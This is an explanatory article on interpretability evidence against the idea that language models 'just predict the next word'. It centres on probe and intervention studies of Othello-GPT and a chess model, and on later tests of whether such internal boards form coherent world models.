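# Interpretability findings as answers to "it's just next-word prediction"

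## What does "just next-word prediction" claim, and which version can be tested?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because every calculation concerns the next piece, people who doubt that the models understand anything often say that they "just predict the next word". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists several similar slogans, including "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots". Since 2022, researchers have answered with evidence from inside the models. For example, they have found a network that tracks the position on an Othello board and a chatbot that represents a rhyme word internally before it writes the line ending in that word. Whether such evidence answers the slogan depends on what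 the speaker means by it.

### How a model predicts and writes text

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words, such as "un", "believ" and "able" (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Developers fix the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, before training. It typically has about 100,000 entries (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026).

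The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers computed in these layers are called activations. The last step converts the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Given "The capital of Germany is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin".

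No programmer writes the rules for this. A model starts with random internal settings, its weights, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the model over real text and, at each position, computes a penalty known as the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the next token is "Berlin". With natural logarithms, a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and the program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to label the data because, as teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) explain, the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to that word, regardless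 of how the model arrived at it, and much of the dispute over the slogan stems from this.

To generate text, the software picks one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. During training, the preceding text always comes from the training data, but during generation it includes the model's own earlier output. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out this mismatch.

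Most developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and reward the outputs that people prefer. This stage, called post-training, changes the weights that the prediction task shaped, so the finished model no longer just follows the statistics of the text it was first trained on.

### Three readings of the slogan

"It just predicts the next word" can describe how text comes out of the model (the output reading), what the developers trained the model to do (the training reading), or what happens inside it (the mechanism reading). The three are easy to confuse, and the mechanism reading then seems more credible than it should because the output reading is obviously true.

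The output reading is true. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan put it flatly, in a passage quoted by Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*: "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". Shanahan did not mean this as a dismissal, and went on to remark that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not met before. The output reading in fact rules out very little, for a mathematical reason. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of any whole text into a series of next-token predictions:

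P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) emphasises that the equation holds for every distribution over texts. It holds for the letters a particular diplomat might write, or for the proofs of a particular mathematician. Anyone who had the exact probabilities on the right side of the equation could draw tokens one at a time and produce texts statistically identical to the originals. A novelist at a typewriter also produces one character at a time, whether or not she has already worked out the ending.

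One practical objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 86 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but not the conclusion that such a model cannot plan. The model may have learned the right plan but made a mistake in carrying it out, in which case a surrounding program that checks the output and backtracks could recover the plan. The tokens also don't have to be prose. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model system whose output includes queries to genetics databases. GeneGPT still produced its output one token at a time, and it scored 0.83 on a genomics test where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

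The training reading is true of a model's initial training but leaves out post-training. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model further functions. They compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40, they say, is still a water displacer even though many people use it on squeaky hinges, because its makers never reformulated it for that purpose. The argument depends on a particular theory of functions, and a critic could object that Play-Doh is still the same paste it was when it was sold as a cleaner.

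A more serious gap in the training reading is that a task does not determine the method used to do it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander points out that natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. For example, there are 81 million ways to pair one four-digit number with another. A model that memorised sums from its training text would have no stored answer for most of those pairs, while a model that could add would lower its loss on all of them.

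Even when training could reward a better method, it may not produce one. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a small puzzle. The input lists the links of a star-shaped network, with several arms running out from a centre, and the model must name in order the points that lead from the centre to a goal at the tip of one arm. It could solve the puzzle easily by starting at the goal, following the only route back to the centre, and reversing it. But in training the model predicts each point with the true earlier points already supplied, so after the first step along the arm it can find every later point by looking up the next link. The model learns that lookup and gets too little guidance on choosing the arm, which is the only step that requires looking ahead. Both the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a rival design called Mamba failed on new puzzles of the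 same kind they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings. So the training task affects what a model learns, but nobody can tell from the task alone whether the model has learned a better method.

On the mechanism reading, a language model contains nothing but surface statistics, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a mass of correlations with no causal model behind them of how the sequence came about. An older kind of language model, the n-gram model, does work this way. It stores a table of how often each word follows each short run of words, usually five or fewer, and predicts from those counts. On the mechanism reading, today's models are the same sort of thing on a vastly larger scale. Unlike the other two readings, this one could be shown false by examining the inside of a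 model.

### Where the mechanism reading comes from

Li and colleagues trace the philosophical side of the worry to a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a system with access only to forms cannot learn the meanings. Gomes and Shyam (2024) retell Bender and Koller's best-known illustration in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. Two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies ever more accurately. Bender and Koller conclude that it never grasps what the words refer to, because it has never been on land. Their argument is more about meaning than mechanism, so it would still apply if the octopus kept an elaborate internal model of the conversation.

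The phrase "stochastic parrot" came a year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper is about the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, biased and undocumented training data, and the harm that follows when readers take fluent synthetic text for the words of someone accountable for it. These concerns do not depend on how a model works inside. The claim about mechanism appears in a short passage on why machine text seems coherent. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. According to the same passage, the text has no grounding in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world" or in an idea of what the reader is thinking.

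Only part of this can be tested. Whether a program can have communicative intent depends partly on what intent is, but whether it has a model of some part of the world, and uses that model to choose tokens, is much closer to an ordinary empirical question. As evidence that models lacked understanding, the paper cited studies in which performance on comprehension tests depended on accidental cues in the questions. But its case against grounding rested on the training data, which "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". That is a reasonable ground for doubting intent, but a weaker one for denying any model of the world, because it requires inferring what a system now contains from how it learned.

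Lin observes that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique and became a general theory of language models only once people detached it from that context. Grzankowski and colleagues add that being a parrot and being a next-word predictor are different claims, since a next-word predictor might in principle be sensitive to meaning. Bender remains sceptical. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. As a claim about frequency, this is wrong, because models answer many kinds of question correctly far more often than a random device would. The defensible version is that nothing in the mechanism connects the output to the facts. This is again the mechanism reading, so testing it requires evidence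 about mechanisms.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to infer that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Those descriptions may all be accurate, but determining whether a system has the capacity takes experiments on the behaviour and inner workings of trained models.

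### What looking inside involves

Research of that kind is called interpretability, and it tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Its simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact off the model's activations. Researchers run the model on many inputs for which they already know the fact, train the probe on the resulting activations, and then test it on new inputs. A probe is linear if it uses only a weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, an experienced mechanic can tell which gear a car is in from the sound of its engine, even though the gearbox doesn't use that sound.

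To test whether a language model uses information in its activations, researchers change some of those activations partway through a computation and leave the input text alone. If the output changes as they predicted, the activations had the role the researchers attributed to them. Similarly, if holding a candle close to a thermostat switches off the heating while the room is still cold, the heating depends on the thermostat's reading.

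Researchers also look for features, which are directions or learned units in a network's activations that each respond to one recognisable concept across many different texts. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of activations, so a feature can be spread across many numbers. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept.

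With these tools, researchers can test the mechanism reading. To refute it, they would need to find a representation of something the model never received as input and show that the model uses it. A probe that recovers the previous word from the activations has found only a copy of the input, which a machine running on surface statistics would also need. By contrast, the network has to work out facts that underlie the tokens but don't appear among them. If changing the representation didn't change the output, a sceptic could fairly call it a by-product.

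Such a result in a small experimental network would refute the general claim that next-token training can never yield more than surface statistics, but a claim about a particular chatbot would need evidence from that chatbot. Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of Othello moves, then searched its activations for a representation of the board.

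## What did the Othello experiments find?

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Players name squares by column and row, so a whole game can be written as a list of squares that begins, for example, E3, D3, C4. The list doesn't record the discs' colours or which discs flip. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times, so anyone who has only the list must follow the game from the start to know which colour is on a square.

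The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5. Suppose Black opens at E3. That traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5, and E4 turns black. White replies at D3, trapping D4, which turns white. White now holds D3, D4 and D5, and Black holds E3, E4 and E5. Black's only legal moves are now C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6, since a disc on any of these traps at least one white disc against a black disc in column E.

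### A network trained on lists of moves

Li and colleagues had a computer generate 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, then trained a network to predict each next move. Because the moves are random, learning strategy doesn't help the network predict them, but learning which moves are legal helps a great deal. After E3 and D3, for example, there are five legal moves, and the network does best by giving each a probability of 1/5. Its loss is then ln 5, or about 1.6, whichever move comes next. Any probability it gives to an illegal square raises the average loss.

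The network, called Othello-GPT, has the same basic design as the GPT models behind ChatGPT but is much smaller. It has eight layers, about 25 million weights, and 512 activations per move at each layer. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are full at the start. Before training, these tokens are arbitrary labels. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, that there are two colours, or that a board exists.

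Li and colleagues gave the trained network partial games it had not seen in training and checked whether its top prediction was a legal move. The prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, which it could not have achieved by repeating memorised sequences. Some of the test positions could also have come up during training, because different move orders can lead to the same board. But the network received only moves, so it would still have had to recognise that two different sequences led to the same position.

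A version trained on human championship games did much worse, with 5.17 per cent illegal moves, though Li and colleagues could collect only about 140,000 of those games. The 0.01 per cent figure also counts only the top prediction. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up all the probability that the network trained on random games gives to illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. A program that sampled its moves from these probabilities would therefore break the rules fairly often near the end.

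### Reading the board from the activations

Legal play does not show how the network finds the legal moves. To test whether it represents the board internally, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one per square, each to classify its square as black, white or empty from the activations at a given layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of at least 20 per cent at every layer. The same kind of probe was wrong 27 to 29 per cent of the time on an untrained network, whose random weights still pass on some information about which moves have occurred. Training had apparently added little that a linear probe could find. Li and colleagues then tried nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer and can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. The error rate of these probes fell to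 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer of the trained network but stayed at about 26 per cent on the untrained one.

A nonlinear probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from Othello-GPT's activations. Li and colleagues trained their probes on the correct boards, which Othello-GPT never saw. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that if the activations held only a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to unpack the list and work out the board from it. She was not impressed by the first paper for this reason. The same probes failed on the untrained network, which partly answers the objection, but training might have put the moves into a form the probe could use more easily without Othello-GPT ever computing a board.

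Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, answered the objection by changing the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the opponent's. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the same network, up from about 75 per cent. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which cannot replay a game of Othello, so the network itself must have worked out who held each square.

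A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose that for some occupied square the network holds a number m, equal to +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes a score

score = am + bt + c

and answers "black" if the score is above zero. In the two cases where the disc is black, the scores are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. In the two cases where it is white, the scores are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. To get all four right, the probe would need 2c to be both positive and negative. No choice of weights can do that, but a probe with a hidden layer can. So the nonlinear probes probably were doing some of the work, though only the small step of turning "mine" into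 "black" by checking whose turn it was.

The new labels also suit the game, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once the colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this scheme in the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads drew only on the moves of the player whose turn it was, and others only on the opponent's. The network also had a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped.

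Others have since repeated the probe result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a probe accuracy of up to 99.5 per cent with the new labels. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the finding to networks trained on games with altered rules. Mitchell found the new evidence much more convincing, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

Even 99 per cent accuracy needs a baseline, because part of the board can be read almost directly from the input. Apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the list. The hard part is knowing which discs have flipped. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier that predicted the board from a record of who placed each disc and when, without working out any flips. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. The linear probe for black and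 white scored only 74 per cent in Garg's tests, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the linear probe scored 99 per cent, against 81 per cent for the classifier, and closed about 92 per cent of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score.

### Changing the board inside the network

The probes did not show whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, so the researchers tested this with interventions. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li, the lead author of the first study, compares the network to a crow that overhears Othello moves and lays out the position in birdseed. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

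For Othello-GPT, the equivalent is to change one square of the internal board without changing the list of moves. Suppose researchers change D4 from white to black in the activations after the moves E3 and D3. On the altered board, C4 is illegal, because the only disc it trapped was the white one on D4. D2 and D6 become legal, because they now trap D3 and D5 against the black disc on D4. C2, C3, C5 and C6 stay legal. C3, for instance, no longer traps D4 but still traps D3 against E3. If the network uses its internal board, it should drop C4, add D2 and D6, and keep the other four moves.

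Li and colleagues made such changes with the help of their nonlinear probes. When they trained a probe, they held the activations fixed and adjusted the probe's weights until it gave the right board. For the intervention, they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations until it gave the board they wanted. Each step of the adjustment is

new x = x − α × ∂L/∂x

where x stands for the activations at the latest move, L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The method worked best when they started at the fourth layer and repeated the change at every later one. A single change is unlikely to last, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the altered disc had gone back to its old colour by the next layer, and the change held only after they had repeated it.

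To score the result, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. In the example above, the altered board has six legal moves. A network unaffected by the change would list the five moves that were legal before and one other. It would wrongly include C4 and leave out D2, D6 or both, making at least two errors.

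After the change, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 tests, compared with 2.68 when Li and colleagues scored its original predictions on the altered boards. Because errors come in pairs, at most about 60 of the 1,000 positions had any. The researchers also ran 1,000 tests with altered boards that no legal game could produce, such as ones with two separate groups of discs. There the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. These tests are the most telling because no list of moves in the training data could have led to such boards, so the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow. Its later layers must be able to work out legal moves from the squares themselves.

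However, some of the suspicion about nonlinear probes also applies to gradient descent, which is powerful enough that, by adjusting hundreds of activations, it might push the network into a strange state that happens to give the right answers. Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler change works just as well. They used their linear probes to get a direction for "mine", "yours" and "empty" at each square, then added the chosen direction, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at each layer. In the example, it is Black's turn, so changing D4 from white to black means pushing the activations towards "mine" for D4. They could also erase a disc by pushing towards "empty".

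| Study | Change to the internal board | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, possible board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also used their interventions to map which squares mattered for a predicted move, changing each occupied square in turn and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, which makes sense because strong players consider the whole board when choosing a move.

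Together, the probes and interventions meet the test for refuting the mechanism reading of "it just predicts the next word". The input doesn't include the colour of a disc after several flips, but the network represents it, and changing that representation changes the predictions as the rules of Othello require. Next-token training can therefore produce more than surface statistics. But Othello-GPT had 20 million games from which to learn a single narrow task, and every prediction depended on the board, whereas predicting ordinary text rarely depends so consistently on tracking any one thing.

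### Other models and chess

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Models already trained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch, so knowledge of language seems to have helped little with the game.

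Yuan and Søgaard also say that the models reach up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", by which they mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without any training that links the two. The measurements in the paper compare models with one another, so they are not a stronger version of the linear probe result. Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, then calculated the cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The mapping was "unsupervised" because the procedure had no information about which activations came from the same position. The similarities ranged from 73 to 97 per cent, and the paper has no table of how often the models got individual squares right.

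Two models could score highly on this measure because they encode the list of moves in similar ways, even if neither has an accurate board. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games were still making illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time. The examples that Yuan and Søgaard plot give some evidence of spatial knowledge, since the token most similar to the predicted square belongs to a square next to it. The retest shows that many kinds of model can learn to make legal moves, but it adds much less to the case for an internal board than the probes and interventions did.

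Chess provides a better test of whether the Othello result was a fluke. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million human games in standard chess notation, which they read and predicted one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not replaying games from memory. Linear probes, choosing among 13 possibilities for each square (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour), were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent on a network with random weights.

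Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent. Before the deletion, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. The remaining failures may be partly due to the crude method, since deleting one pawn also made the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

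The chess network also represented the players' skill, which is not shown on the board. A linear probe distinguished games by weak players from games by strong ones about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent on a random network. When Karvonen added a direction for skill to the activations, the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. Presumably the random opening had led the network to predict the moves of poor players. The chess results suggest that the Othello network trained on championship games did badly because it had too few games to learn from, since Karvonen's training set was about 120 times as large.

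### Late in the game

Othello-GPT's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues identified the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the move predictions were correct. If the network always worked out the board and then used it to find the legal moves, the moves would never be correct at an earlier layer than the board. But from about move 30 onwards they sometimes were, and this happened more often as the game went on. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues counted the board as complete once 90 per cent of it was right, or once the squares needed to make each legal move were right.

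They suggest that the network uses shortcuts late in the game. By then few squares are empty, and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so it may be enough to know which squares are empty and roughly what surrounds them. Even so, the network still used the board. When Nanda and colleagues changed discs after move 30, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the change. The network apparently has several ways of finding a legal move, and using the board is one of them. Researchers who examined its individual units in 2024 concluded that it computes even the board from many narrow rules, each covering a few squares.

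## Is the model's Othello board a world model or a collection of local rules?

By February 2025, Melanie Mitchell accepted that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. But in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she still doubted that this was the kind of model a person would use to think about the game.

### What Mitchell asks of a world model

Researchers have no agreed definition of "world model". In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell compares three definitions from the literature and draws four requirements from them. A world model must capture something causal about the world. It must be abstract, or compressed, and so more than a huge set of statistical associations. It must also be efficient, so that the system can get answers from it without much extra work, and relevant to the system's tasks.

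She also borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer, and illustrates it with the solar system. A look-up table holds only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. A simulator that includes gravity can also work out what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier.

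Mitchell judges Othello-GPT's board to be causal and relevant because of the interventions, but says nobody has yet shown that it is abstract or efficient. The interventions show that the representation has effects inside the network, which is a different sense of "causal" from the one in her definition. Her definition requires a model of cause and effect in the world, which in Othello would include how a move changes the board. The interventions test the link between a board and its legal moves, but they don't show whether the network has a general rule for flipping discs.

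### A rule for part of one row

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) is an interim report by four researchers, including Adam Karvonen, from a training programme run by Neel Nanda. They studied the network's neurons, the individual units that each output one number. One early neuron follows this rule:

IF the latest move is A4, AND B4 holds a disc, AND C4 holds a disc, THEN shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

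Here "yours" means the player who has just moved, because the board is now described from the other player's side. The rule is a sensible guess because a disc placed at A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, giving that player all four squares. But the new disc may have trapped discs in another direction and flipped none in row 4. The neuron then pushes B4 or C4 towards the wrong owner, and later layers have to correct the error.

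This neuron's rule applies only to one end of row 4, whereas a programmer would write one procedure for flipping discs and run it in every direction from every square. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, between 15 and 18 for each square, and the researchers found highly accurate detectors for about three-quarters of them in three of the later layers. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal later in the game.

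The researchers conjectured that the network works out who holds each square by adding up many rules that are usually right, instead of running one short algorithm. They could not rule out that it also has such an algorithm. Mitchell wrote that if the conjecture is correct, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circular motions together, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system.

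Later work measured how much of the network such rules explain. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees across several layers, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons seriously damaged its predictions, so the network depends on the rules they follow.

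However, more than half the neurons in that layer did not fit. Some may follow rules too long for a tree with four questions. But Singh and colleagues also cite research that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't use local rules. "Bag of heuristics" describes a large part of the network, but probably not all of it.

### Can local rules make up a world model?

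The rule about A4 changes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4. Other rules change the same record, and later neurons use the result. Local rules are therefore one way to compute an internal board, so finding them doesn't show that the board is missing. Changing one disc in the activations also alters the whole set of predicted legal moves in a way that it wouldn't if the network went straight from moves to predictions through separate rules.

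The network's design may also make heuristics hard to avoid. A person following a game updates one board up to 60 times, starting each time from the previous position. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed about earlier moves. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that if one layer had a tidy component for working out flips, it would need the finished board after move 19 to process move 20. But the same layer would produce that board, so it would arrive too late. The network has to work from provisional estimates of the board instead. Another commenter thought it plausible that a bag of heuristics is close to the best a network of this design can do.

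Still, how the network computes the board affects how far its ability generalizes. A single general procedure for flips would work anywhere on a board of any size, while local rules work only in the cases the network learned during training. Mitchell's example is a 10-by-10 board, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it would fail that test however it computed the board.

*MetaOthello* tests abstraction more fairly by training one network on two games with the same rules but different tokens. The token for C4 in ordinary Othello, for example, might stand for a distant square in the other game. The directions that represented the two boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Rotating one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. When the researchers fed the network an ordinary game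 and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the matching moves in the other game almost perfectly.

The internal board is therefore abstract in that it does not depend on which token names which square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also looked for structure that separate probes for each square would miss, since a square and the colour of its disc are distinct concepts. Neither result shows that the network has a general rule for flips, because a collection of local rules would work just as well with renamed squares.

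### Do the predictions fit one consistent board?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network's predictions fit together as they would if it tracked the true state. They use a simple game to show why checking that each predicted move is legal is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

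Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. In Othello, for example, the openings E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 produce the same board, and White's only legal moves are then D3 and F5. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after either opening for the rest of the game.

The distinction test takes pairs of sequences that lead to different states and looks for continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences the network predicts that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network captures. In both tests, the network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

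The researchers applied the tests to the two Othello networks from the first study, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They also trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Some of these networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. Finally, the researchers added detours by sometimes replacing a network's move or turn with a random legal one and making it continue from there.

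| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with no detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

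The network trained on random games, the one behind the best-known probe results, passed every test. The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes did not pass them all, even though it found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of points. A linear probe could also read the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time. So a network can encode a location that a probe can read and still make predictions that don't fit any single map. The map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

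In the detour test, the streets stayed open and the network had to recover from turns it had not chosen. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) instead described a test in which the researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets. The article also used the Othello board as an example of a model that researchers look for and find only in fragments. That doesn't fit the Othello scores of 0.98 to 1.00 in the study it drew on for Manhattan.

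The compression test may be too strict for networks trained on human games. It assumes that only the current board matters, but earlier moves also carry information about the players, which Karvonen's chess network used to estimate their skill. A perfect predictor of human play could therefore give different predictions for the same board reached through different openings. It might also give some legal but terrible moves a probability below the 1 per cent threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) treats the reliance on such thresholds as a weakness and proposes a test without one.

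These objections do not account for the detour results, which involve no threshold. The network trained on championship games failed to finish a legal game about a third of the time when only one move in a hundred was chosen for it. Random games and random walks give a network many routes to the same state, which probably helps it learn what those routes have in common. Ordinary text is presumably more like championship games in this respect, so the best Othello result comes from unusually favourable training data.

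### Can the network use its board for a new task?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained network does when it has to learn something new. They compare the question to the step from Kepler, who could predict the planets' orbits, to Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and applied to other problems as well. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. The true law is

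F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best matched the network's answers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses and distances.

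For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. They then checked how it labelled other sequences of moves, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that reach different boards.

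On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design, given the same labelled examples, scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal moves. Next-move training encourages this because the correct predictions are the same for those boards. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

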